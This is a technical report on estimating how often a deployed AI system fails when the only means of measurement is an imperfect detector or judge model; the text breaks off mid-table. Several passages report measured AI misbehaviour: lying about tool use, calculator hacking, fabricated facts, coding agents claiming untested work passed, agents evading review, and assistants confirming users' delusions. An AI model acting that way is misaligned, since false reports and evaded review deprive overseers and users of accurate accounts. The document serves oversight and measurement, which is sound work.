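# Estimating how often a deployed AI system fails, using an imperfect detector, when failures are rare

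## What is being estimated, and from what data

Quantification is the task of estimating what fraction of a collection of unlabelled items belongs to some class. For example, epidemiologists want to know how common a disease is across thousands of medical reports, and political scientists want to know what share of blog posts supports a candidate. Neither group much cares how any particular report or post is classified. González, Castaño and colleagues (2016), in *A Review on Quantification Learning*, credit George Forman with the first formal definition for machine learning, in 2005. In that definition, the task is to use labelled examples to build a procedure, called a quantifier, that takes an unlabelled set and returns its class proportions.

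The developer of a deployed AI system has the same problem. The system produces millions of outputs, and some are failures, meaning outputs of whatever kind the developer wants to count, such as harmful, deceptive, or wrong ones. The fraction of deployment outputs that are failures is the prevalence, written π. People cannot read all the outputs, so the developer uses a detector to score or flag each one. The detector may be a classifier or a second language model acting as a judge.

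Even a very low prevalence can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a model that appears safe rarely produces harmful outputs but would still produce some at the scale of a deployment. Low rates are also hard to measure. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, and warned that because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported numbers.

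### The data

Two bodies of data bear on π. The large one consists of deployment outputs that carry only the detector's verdict. The small one is a validation sample: outputs with trusted labels, usually from people, which the detector has also scored. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe this arrangement for language models, with a few outputs that both a human and a judge model have labelled and a much larger pool that only the judge has seen. (Some papers, among them *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), call the validation sample a calibration dataset.)

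The detector's training data are a third set and should be kept out of the validation sample, because a detector usually performs better on examples it was trained on. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) keeps training, validation and test data separate for its quantifier.

Estimating π also requires choosing a unit to count. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) count user views at Pinterest, so a violating image with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as one with a single view. A chatbot developer could count responses, conversations or users, and would get a different π for each. In this report, the unit is one output.

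### Classifying each output and estimating a total

The obvious quantifier is the flag rate, the fraction of deployment outputs that the detector flags. This method is called classify and count. A better classifier does not necessarily give a better count. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) compares a classifier that makes 10 false alarms and misses 10 positives with one that makes 8 false alarms and misses 10. The table shows both, as detectors A and B, on a sample of 1,000 outputs with 50 failures, and adds a much worse detector C.

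| Detector | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Non-failures flagged | Errors in all | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 48 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

B makes the fewest errors but is the only one to get the total wrong. C misses half the failures, and half its flags are false, yet its count is exactly right. Accurate classification requires few errors of either kind, but a count is correct whenever the number of missed failures equals the number of false flags.

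The errors cancel at only one prevalence. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are failures, detector C, with the same error rates, flags about 31. A quantifier therefore has to correct for the errors, which requires an estimate of how often each kind occurs.

### The quantities, in one example

Take a deployment of 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, so that π = 0.0001. The detector flags 80% of the failures and 0.1% of everything else. This will be the standing example throughout. Write Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 for any other output, D = 1 for a flag and D = 0 for none. The expected counts, rounded, make up a confusion table:

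| | Failure (Y = 1) | Not a failure (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | 80 true positives | 1,000 false positives | 1,080 |
| Not flagged (D = 0) | 20 false negatives | 998,900 true negatives | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The developer sees only the column on the right and wants to know the bottom row. The four cells in the middle are unknown.

- The true-positive rate, TPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the fraction of failures that the detector flags, here 0.80. Other names for it are sensitivity and recall.
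- The false-positive rate, FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the fraction of non-failures that it flags, here 0.001. One minus the FPR is the specificity.
- J = TPR − FPR, or Youden's J, is the gap between the two, here 0.799. If J is zero, the detector flags failures and non-failures equally often and its flags carry no information about π.
- Precision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the fraction of flagged outputs that are failures, here 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%.

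A detector with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.001 is already good. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, describes an FPR about eight times as high, 0.0082, as very low.

Many detectors give each output a score s between 0 and 1 and flag the output when s passes a threshold. TPR and FPR then depend on the threshold as well as the detector. A detector is calibrated in a given population if a fraction s of the outputs it scores s are failures, that is, if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every s. If only 10% of the outputs scored 0.5 are failures, that score is too high. A detector calibrated in one population may not be calibrated in another, and many of the problems with rare failures come from forgetting this.

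### Why the labelled data are enriched

When failures are rare, almost nobody trains a detector on data with the natural share of failures. Esuli and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a million. A training set with one patient and 999,999 healthy people would probably yield a useless classifier, so developers collect every available positive case and discard many of the negatives. The result is enriched data, in which failures are much more common than in deployment.

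Builders of safety classifiers for language models do the same at less extreme rates. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tried both oversampling and undersampling to raise the harmful share of its prompt-response training pairs from 3.6% to 20%.

Validation samples need enrichment even more. If the developer labels 1,000 randomly chosen deployment outputs and π = 0.0001, the expected number of failures among them is 0.1. About nine times in ten, the sample contains no failures, so the developer can't estimate the TPR from it. Even a sample as large as those a big company uses for monitoring would contain few failures. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes production rates of undesirable behaviour estimated from at least on the order of 200,000 conversations per model. At one failure in 10,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20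 failures.

Enriching the training data and enriching the validation sample have different effects. Enriching the training data changes the detector itself. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a safety classifier for Taiwanese users, one trained on data with the natural unsafe share of 7.2% and the other on balanced data. The balanced version had slightly higher recall but also a higher FPR. This does not harm the estimate of π as long as the developer measures the TPR and FPR of the finished detector. If those measurements are made on an enriched validation sample, however, they may not hold in deployment.

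### What carries over to deployment

They do hold under an assumption called label shift, or prior probability shift: between the labelled data and deployment only the prevalence changes, while failures as a group look the same in both places, and so do non-failures. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write it as

p(x | y) = q(x | y) for every x and y,

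where x is everything the detector sees of an output, y is its true label, p describes the labelled data and q describes deployment.

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that a case-control study in medicine has this form. The investigators fix the proportion of infected people by design and then apply what they learned to a random sample of the population. Enrichment by label works the same way. If the developer draws failures at random from all failures, and non-failures at random from all non-failures, each sampled group represents the group it came from, whatever the proportion of failures in the sample.

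Lipton and colleagues use this assumption to show that the detector's TPR and FPR are the same in both places. A fixed detector's verdict depends on the true label only through x. If the distribution of x within failures is the same in both places, the detector flags the same fraction of failures in each, and that fraction is the TPR. The same argument applied to non-failures covers the FPR.

They also require that the labelled data contain examples of every class that occurs in deployment, and that the detector's confusion matrix be invertible, which with two classes means that J is not zero. Igiraneza and colleagues make a somewhat weaker assumption than full label shift. They require only that the detector's scores have the same distribution within each class in the labelled data and in deployment, so the outputs themselves can differ in ways that do not affect the scores.

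Label shift is an empirical assumption that p(x | y) stays fixed while the failure rate changes. The usual alternative, covariate shift, holds fixed the chance that an output with given features is a failure and lets the mix of features change. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pneumonia epidemic, in which the symptoms of the disease stay the same but a cough becomes much stronger evidence of it. González and colleagues note that almost all quantification algorithms assume a fixed p(x | y), and say this assumption has to be checked for each application. Failures in deployment may well differ from the ones a red team wrote for the labelled set, in which case the TPR was measured on the wrong kind of failure.

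Precision does not carry over even when label shift holds perfectly. *PhreshPhish* (2025), on detecting phishing websites, gives the formula, which in the present notation is

precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

In a validation sample of 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures, the standing detector flags, on average, 800 of the failures and 1 of the non-failures. Its TPR and FPR are 0.80 and 0.001, as in deployment, but its precision is 800/801, or 99.9%, compared with 7.4% in deployment. Precision is lower in deployment because non-failures outnumber failures by about ten thousand to one, so even a small FPR produces far more false positives than true positives.

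Predicted probabilities are wrong for the same reason. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on data that are half failures, and it gives an output a score of 0.99. Since the prior odds were even, the output's features must be 99 times as common among failures as among non-failures. In deployment the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that this output is a failure are 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. Igiraneza and colleagues observe that an output whose features carry no information about its class gets a score equal to the training prevalence. In this example that score is 0.5, but the correct probability in deployment is 0.0001.

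Experimental results are mostly consistent with the algebra. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews SMOTE, a technique for generating synthetic examples of a rare class, and covers studies that compared models with and without oversampling. Of the 14 that measured calibration, 9 found it worse after oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results. Correcting the scores by redoing the odds calculation requires knowing π, which is the quantity being estimated.

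### Where an estimate can go wrong

An estimate of π can miss for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious bias comes from detector errors. The standing detector flags 1,080 outputs where there are 100 failures. With ten times as much traffic, it would flag about 10,800 outputs for 1,000 failures, so more data would not change the ratio. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes the same point about the raw rate that a judge model reports. If the TPR and FPR are known, a correction can remove this bias. The simplest correction, the adjusted count, subtracts the FPR from the flag rate and divides the result by J.

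Finite samples also add noise to the estimate of π. Even with an FPR of exactly 0.001, the number of false positives in a million outputs varies between such deployments with a standard deviation of about 32, compared with 80 true positives. Using more outputs reduces the effect of this variation on the estimate. The developer also has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a validation sample far smaller than the deployment, and errors in those estimates carry over to the estimate of π. More labels reduce these errors.

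Failed assumptions are harder to deal with, because collecting more outputs or more labels of the same kind will not reveal them. Suppose the validation sample gives a precise FPR estimate of 0.001, but ordinary deployment outputs are slightly stranger than the labelled non-failures and have an FPR of 0.0011. The difference adds 100 false positives, as many as there are failures in the whole deployment. Correcting with the validation FPR then gives an estimate of π that is more than twice the true value, and a confidence interval that assumes label shift does not account for this error.

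## Counting flagged outputs without correction

Every flag lands either on a failure or on an ordinary output. Failures make up a fraction π of the deployment and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them, so they contribute π·TPR to the flag rate. Non-failures contribute (1 − π)·FPR. The expected flag rate is therefore

P(D = 1) = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = FPR + J·π.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation for a language model acting as judge. The right-hand form is linear in π. The flag rate equals the FPR when there are no failures and rises with slope J as π increases, where J is below 1 for any imperfect detector.

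Subtracting π gives the bias of classify and count:

flag rate − π = FPR·(1 − π) − (1 − TPR)·π.

The first term is the share of outputs that are false positives, and the second is the share that are missed failures. They cancel only when

π = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The count is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. For the standing detector, that prevalence is 0.001/0.201, or about one failure in 200 outputs. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) derives the same result and notes that every classifier gives the correct count at one prevalence.

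The table gives the expected number of flags in a million outputs for the standing detector (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.001).

| True failures | Expected flags | Flags divided by failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,950 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 4,995 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,799 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1,080 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 1,008 | 101 |
| 0 | 1,000 | – |

At 100 failures per million, the flagged count is nearly 11 times the true number of failures. At lower failure rates, the flag rate stays close to the FPR. The ratio in the last column is J + FPR/π, so once π is far below the FPR, each tenfold drop in π multiplies the ratio by about ten.

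The FPR affects the count much more than the TPR does here. Raising the TPR from 0.80 to 1 would add 20 flags to the 1,080, while halving the FPR would remove 500. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's labelling model. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false, and with a TPR of 0.90 the measured rate is 90% too high. They therefore tune their prompts to minimise the FPR, subject to a constraint on recall.

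Tasche proves that the absolute error never exceeds the larger of the FPR and 1 − TPR. At low prevalence it is close to the FPR, here a tenth of a percentage point. An error of that size is acceptable if failures occur in 20% of outputs, but it makes the estimate useless if they occur in 0.01%, because the error is then about ten times the true rate.

### Changes in the failure rate

The flag rate also understates relative changes in the failure rate, which matters to a developer who accepts that its level is wrong but wants to use it to track trends. If a fix halves failures in the standing example from 100 to 50 per million, expected flags fall by only 3.7%, from 1,080 to 1,040 per million. In general, the percentage change in the flag rate equals the percentage change in π multiplied by J·π/(FPR + J·π), which is 7.4% in this example.

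Chance variation can easily hide a drop of 40 flags, because the difference in flag counts between two independent samples of a million outputs each has a standard deviation of about 46. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halving at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about ten million outputs before the fix and ten million after it.

Even that calculation assumes that the FPR stays constant. If it fell from 0.00100 to 0.00096, perhaps because users started asking about different things, the number of flags would also fall by 40 with no change in failures. A rise of the same size would cancel the fix's effect on the number of flags. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises in their measured rate as suspect. When an alert fires, they relabel the same sampled items and send the most influential positives to human experts before accepting the rise as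 real.

If the FPR holds steady, it cancels when one flag rate is subtracted from another, leaving J times the change in π, but it does not cancel when one is divided by the other. A developer's claim that failures per million fell by at least 40 is therefore better supported than a claim that they fell by 3.7%.

### Why balanced training data do not help

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, demonstrated the problem using a text classifier trained on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. The classifier reached an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of nearly 90% in cross-validation. When Forman varied the share of positives in the test set, the classifier overestimated that share if positives were scarcer than in training and underestimated it if they were more common.

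This happens because the flag rate is a linear function of the true failure rate, π. A detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has an F-measure of 90% on balanced data, and its flag rate is 0.1 + 0.8π. It flags 14% of outputs when 5% are failures, 50% when 50% are, and 86% when 95% are. In the standing deployment it would flag about 10% of all outputs, a thousand times the true rate. The cross-validation score does not reveal this error, because the test folds have the same balance as the training data.

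Forman then ran the comparison on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the training and test proportions independently. With 20% of the test examples positive, classify and count still gave the wrong answer when training data was added. It did best when about 30% of the training examples were positive, so matching the training proportion to the test proportion would not have fixed the error either.

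A classifier that maximises accuracy on data with few positives leans towards the negative class and undercounts. Balancing the training set removes that lean, but Forman calls balancing ill-conceived as a way of making false positives and false negatives cancel, and also rejects tuning the threshold during training for that purpose. Both methods would require knowing the prevalence in deployment beforehand. A threshold at which the two error rates are equal gives a correct count only when half the outputs are failures.

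In 2015, Barranquero and colleagues proposed training a classifier specifically for counting, by rewarding it both for finding positives and for getting the total right on the training data. Tasche examined this proposal in a model where the scores of positives and negatives follow two overlapping normal curves and 25% of the training population is positive. When the two goals had equal weight, the best classifier flagged more than 25% of the training population, so it miscounted even without a change in prevalence. Giving more weight to the total fixed this. Even then, Tasche concludes, counting without adjustment can work only if deployment has the same prevalence as the training data or nearly the same. Enriched training data don't meet this condition, because they deliberately contain a larger share of positives than deployment does.

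Forman's tests stopped at 5% positives, and he noted that evaluating rarer classes properly would take a much larger benchmark. The experiments therefore don't directly cover prevalences of one in a thousand, but the algebra does. It also shows when an uncorrected count would be good enough. Suppose the detector kept its TPR of 0.80 but had an FPR of 0.00002. It would flag 100 outputs for 100 failures, 180 for 200 and 60 for 50. It would be a usable monitor because its FPR is well below the prevalence, but the developer would have to establish that FPR somehow.

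### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed published rates for a deployed language model come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). This OpenAI group wanted to forecast, before release, how often a new model would misbehave. They sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the unreleased model write the next response. A grader for each category of misbehaviour, built on GPT-5 Thinking, then labelled the responses. The forecast for each category was the fraction of responses its grader flagged. After release, the same graders labelled real traffic from the new model, and the group compared the measured rates with the forecasts.

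The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. They came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and the sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. For GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts in 20 categories before looking at the measured rates, though after the model's release. A selection, in flags per 100,000 responses:

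| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The forecasts predicted the direction of large changes well, but on the study's main score they were no better on average than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

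The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own production conversations. Comparing the regenerated responses with real GPT-5.4 traffic isolates flaws in the simulated environment, such as tools that behave differently. Comparing them with the responses GPT-5.4 gave in the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the production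 one, which they have since addressed.

This breakdown cannot show grader error because the same grader produced every number being compared. The paper acknowledges that its rates are outputs of fixed measurement procedures "which have been validated but may be imperfect". OpenAI had already validated the graders for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

### When one grader measures both sides

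Suppose the true failure rate is π₁ in the simulation and π₂ in production. If the grader's error rates are the same in both, it reports rates of FPR + J·π₁ and FPR + J·π₂. These are equal when π₁ = π₂, whatever the FPR and TPR are. Agreement between the reported rates is good evidence that the simulation resembles production, but it isn't evidence that either rate is close to the true failure rate.

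A high FPR can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per 100,000 in simulation and 4 per 100,000 in production, so the forecast is off by a factor of four. A grader with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 10 per 100,000 would flag about 10.8 outputs per 100,000 in simulation and 13.2 in production, and the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of only 1.2.

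The reported rates do put an upper limit on the graders' FPRs. For example, the reported rate for mental health in GPT-5.4 is about 5 per 100,000 responses. An FPR of 1 in 10,000 would be very low for most classifiers, but it would produce about 10 false positives per 100,000 responses, twice the number of flags reported. In 700,000 responses, there would be about 70 false positives, give or take 8, compared with about 35 flags in total. The grader's FPR on this traffic therefore cannot be much above 5 per 100,000.

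Within that limit, the true rate could still be almost anything from zero up. With a TPR of 0.80:

- If the FPR is 0, the true rate is 6.25 per 100,000.
- If the FPR is 4 per 100,000, four-fifths of the flags are false and the true rate is about 1.25.
- If the FPR is 5 per 100,000, every flag is false and the category contains no failures.

A lower TPR would raise the first two figures. OpenAI would have to know the FPR to within about one in 100,000 to tell these cases apart. Conversely, if the *true* rate were 5 per 100,000 and the FPR were 1 in 10,000, the grader would flag about 14 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate.

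Large differences between rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The grader for lying about tools flagged 65.0 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 206.8 from GPT-5.4. If its error rates were the same for both models, the true rate rose by at least 141.8 per 100,000, since J cannot exceed 1. Similar reasoning suggests that the calculator-hacking miss was real, because a constant FPR of at most about 1.7 per 100,000 cannot explain a measured rate of 35.2. Both conclusions could be wrong if the grader makes more mistakes on one set of responses than the other. For example, a new model may write in a style that triggers more false alarms.

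Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts without OpenAI's private data. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final responses. A GPT-5 Thinking judge labelled these responses in 19 categories. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate 95% of the time. That is still useful to an outside auditor because the rates span four orders of magnitude. Errors were much larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step tasks, which WildChat mostly lacks. The production rates again came from the same grading system, so the factor of 11 leaves out any error that the estimates and the production rates share.

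Sheahan and Carroll did try a second judge in a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies. Replacing the original judge with one based on OpenAI's older o3 model left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is reassuring about the ranking but weak evidence about the actual failure rates, because FPR + J·π rises with π for any useful judge. Two useful judges with error rates that are constant across models would rank the models identically even if one flagged ten times as many outputs as the other. The judges could also share blind spots, and Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

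### Adding a second check

A 2026 study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions took more trouble over false positives. It looked for agents that oversold their work, for instance by claiming that tests had passed when nobody had run them, and for agents that weakened or bypassed a review process. In the public part of the data, a language-model judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of review in 1.9%. (One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, so the second figure depends heavily on whose sessions were in the dataset.)

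While developing the judge's instructions, the researchers gave each session flagged as severe to a second model. This verifier wrote the strongest case it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the flag. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

When a verifier of this kind has the final word, its effect on the error rates is easy to write down. If it upholds a fraction a of the correct flags and a fraction b of the false ones, the pair of models together has

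TPR′ = a·TPR and FPR′ = b·FPR.

The verifier lowers both rates. It doesn't check the failures that the first judge missed, so it cannot raise the TPR. Adding a verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 to the standing detector lowers the TPR to 0.72 and the FPR to 0.0001. With 100 failures in a million outputs, the pair flags 172 outputs instead of 1,080, so the count overestimates failures by a factor of 1.7 instead of 10.8.

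At a prevalence of 2%, the same verifier makes the count less accurate. The detector alone would flag 1.70% of outputs, which is already too few, and the two together would flag 1.45%. A strict verifier helps when failures are very rare but can do harm when prevalence is near 2%, unless the developer measures the error rates of the whole pipeline. Two language models may also wrongly flag the same sessions, in which case b is closer to 1 and the verifier removes few false flags.

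### Other published rates

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude could distort a user's values, actions or view of reality. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the severity of the rest. The most common severe type of distortion, in which the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

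The 95% confidence intervals cover only sampling variation. With about 1,140 flagged conversations, such an interval runs from roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. If the pipeline's false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, 150 of the 1,140 would be false positives, and removing them would lower the estimate by more than twice the interval's half-width. The screening model instead biases the estimate downward, since it kept only about 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating.

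The validation results don't show which effect is larger. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. A moderate conversation rated as severe counts as agreement by that standard, but it is a false positive in the severe rate. Sharma and colleagues also describe their rates of actual harm, as opposed to potential harm, as a likely lower bound, because users often don't return to report what happened. That is plausible if false positives are few. But their rate for actual distortion of reality is only 0.048%, so even a low false positive rate could make it an overestimate.

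An uncorrected rate can also be far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge monitoring production agents that handle transactions, and reported its recall as about 0.2, counted over patterns of failure rather than individual turns. With so many misses, a reported rate near zero reveals little about the true rate, and even a reported rate of 0% cannot bound it without human labels. The paper treats any nonzero rate from such a judge as an undercount, which is correct only if false positives are negligible. With a TPR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.001, the flagged rate equals the true rate at 0.125%, or about one failure in 800, and the judge would overcount if failures were rarer than that.

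None of these studies corrects its headline rates for detector error. *Catching One in Five* works through a correction, but only as an illustration, because its recall figure and its flag rate count different units. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that researchers who use language-model judges also routinely report raw scores as estimates of quality, without a correction or a confidence interval.

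Pinterest is a partial exception. Dobi and colleagues publish the uncorrected rate by default, but they monitor the labelling model's TPR and FPR against human labels. They apply the correction when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Below the first limit, false positives make up less than a tenth of the flags, compared with 93% in the standing example.

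## The adjusted count and its instability near zero prevalence

The expected flag rate is FPR + J·π. If the developer knows the detector's error rates, π is the only unknown in that equation, and solving for it gives the adjusted count:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (flag rate − FPR) / J.

In the standing example, the detector flags 1,079.9 outputs per million on average, which earlier tables rounded to 1,080. Subtracting 1,000 (the FPR times a million outputs) leaves 79.9, and dividing that by J (0.799) gives 100, the true number of failures. The subtraction removes 0.1 too many flags because only 999,900 of the outputs are non-failures, and dividing by J instead of the slightly larger TPR corrects for this.

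The formula works at any prevalence. If a fix halves the failures to 50 per million, expected flags fall only to 1,039.95, but the adjusted count falls to 50.

Several fields arrived at this correction separately. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) traces it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 for estimating disease prevalence from screening tests, and epidemiologists still call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Forman derived it for machine learning in 2005 by writing out the confusion table and solving for the number of positives. In 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applied it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* points out that the estimator in that paper is the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

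With known error rates, the adjusted count is unbiased. In practice the developer has to estimate the TPR and FPR, and the correction depends on the quality of those estimates. Forman estimated them by cross-validation on the training data, in tests with 20% positives. With only 10 positive training examples, the adjusted count was too low, and adding negative examples made the underestimate worse. With more positive examples, it converged on 20%.

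### The variance

Three estimated quantities go into the adjusted count. The flag rate, written r here, comes from N deployment outputs. The FPR comes from n₀ labelled non-failures, and the TPR from n₁ labelled failures. The delta method approximates the variance of the result by asking how far a small error in each input moves the estimate. Differentiating the formula gives:

- an error of ε in the flag rate moves the estimate by ε/J;
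- an error of ε in the FPR moves it by −(1 − π)·ε/J;
- an error of ε in the TPR moves it by −π·ε/J.

An error in the FPR has weight 1 − π because it changes the number of flags the developer expects from non-failures, which are nearly all of the outputs. The weight on an error in the TPR is only π, since that error affects just the flags expected from failures, which are rare.

Each input is a proportion, so its variance has the usual form p(1 − p)/n. If the three samples are independent, the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

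Var ≈ [ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + π²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / J².

We call these the deployment term, the FPR term and the TPR term. Vaz and colleagues prove a central limit theorem with the same three parts that applies to any function of an output's features, not just a yes-or-no flag.

Some published formulas contain only the deployment term. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives a variance for the adjusted count that shrinks to zero as the unlabelled sample grows. This is correct if the TPR and FPR are known exactly. If they are estimated from a validation sample, the formula omits the error that more traffic cannot reduce. Vaz and colleagues cover the opposite case, where the unlabelled sample is so much larger than the labelled one that the deployment term vanishes and only the other two terms remain. A developer with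 millions of outputs and a few thousand labels is close to that case.

Vaz and colleagues also prove that, under label shift, the worst-case squared error of any estimator shrinks no faster than one divided by the size of the smaller sample, labelled or unlabelled, so no method can overcome a shortage of labels. The adjusted count, limited to values between 0 and 1, achieves this rate. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all prevalences and ignores constant factors, so an estimator that achieves the rate can still be useless when the prevalence is one in ten thousand.

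### The standing example with a validation sample

Suppose the developer has a validation sample of 10,000 labelled non-failures and 200 labelled failures, which is large compared with the samples in the studies described below. The deployment still has a million outputs, of which 100 are failures.

The observed FPR has a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999/10,000), or about 0.00032. Dividing by J gives its contribution to the standard error of the prevalence estimate, 0.0004, which is four times the true prevalence. If the developer knew both error rates exactly, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.00004, which is good enough for a rough estimate. Uncertainty in the TPR contributes only 0.0000035, even though the TPR is measured on 200 failures and known only to within about six percentage points.

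The table repeats the calculation at other prevalences with the same validation sample. All figures except those in the last column are in failures per million outputs.

| True failures | From the deployment sample | From the FPR | From the TPR | Total standard error | Relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 460 | 316 | 7,080 | 7,102 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 392 | 354 | 541 | 5% |
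| 1,000 | 53 | 395 | 35 | 400 | 40% |
| 100 | 41 | 396 | 4 | 398 | 398% |

The contribution of the FPR barely changes from row to row, so the standard error never falls much below 400 per million, however rare failures are. When a fifth of all outputs are failures, an error of that size is negligible, and uncertainty about the TPR matters much more. The two contributions are equal at a prevalence of about 1.1%. Below that, labelling more failures does little to make the count more precise. In the bottom row, a hundred times as many labelled failures would leave the standard error at 398 per million, and ten times as much traffic would lower it only to 396. More labelled non-failures would help, but a large number would be needed.

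A developer who used the formula that assumes the detector's error rates are known would report a standard error of about 40 per million, a tenth of the correct one. The resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate only about 15% of the time.

The full formula can also mislead, because its inputs are estimates. With 1,000 labelled non-failures instead of 10,000, the developer would expect one false flag in the validation sample and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If there are none, the estimated FPR is zero, and so is its term in the formula. The developer would then subtract nothing, divide 1,080 flags by 0.80, and report 1,350 failures per million with a standard error of 63, when the true figure is 100. The plain standard error is unreliable in this situation, though better intervals exist for samples with few or no errors.

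Dividing by J² increases the variance most for weak detectors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. A detector with a J of 0.2 multiplies every error in the flag rate by five. *Catching One in Five* studies a judge with a recall of about 0.2 and includes a table of corrected rates. If the judge flags 10% of cases, the corrected rate is 50% with no false alarms but 33% with an FPR of 5%. The detection threshold affects both J and the FPR, so changing it can greatly change the variance.

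### Estimates below zero

The adjusted count is negative whenever the deployment flag rate is lower than the FPR measured in the validation sample, which happens often when prevalence is near zero. In the next table, the detector flags exactly 1,080 deployment outputs and the estimated TPR is exactly 0.80. Only the number of flags among the 10,000 labelled non-failures varies, and its expected value is 10.

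| False flags in the validation sample | Chance of this number | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 725 |
| 7 | 9% | 475 |
| 9 | 13% | 225 |
| 10 | 13% | 100 |
| 11 | 11% | −25 |
| 13 | 7% | −275 |
| 15 | 3% | −526 |

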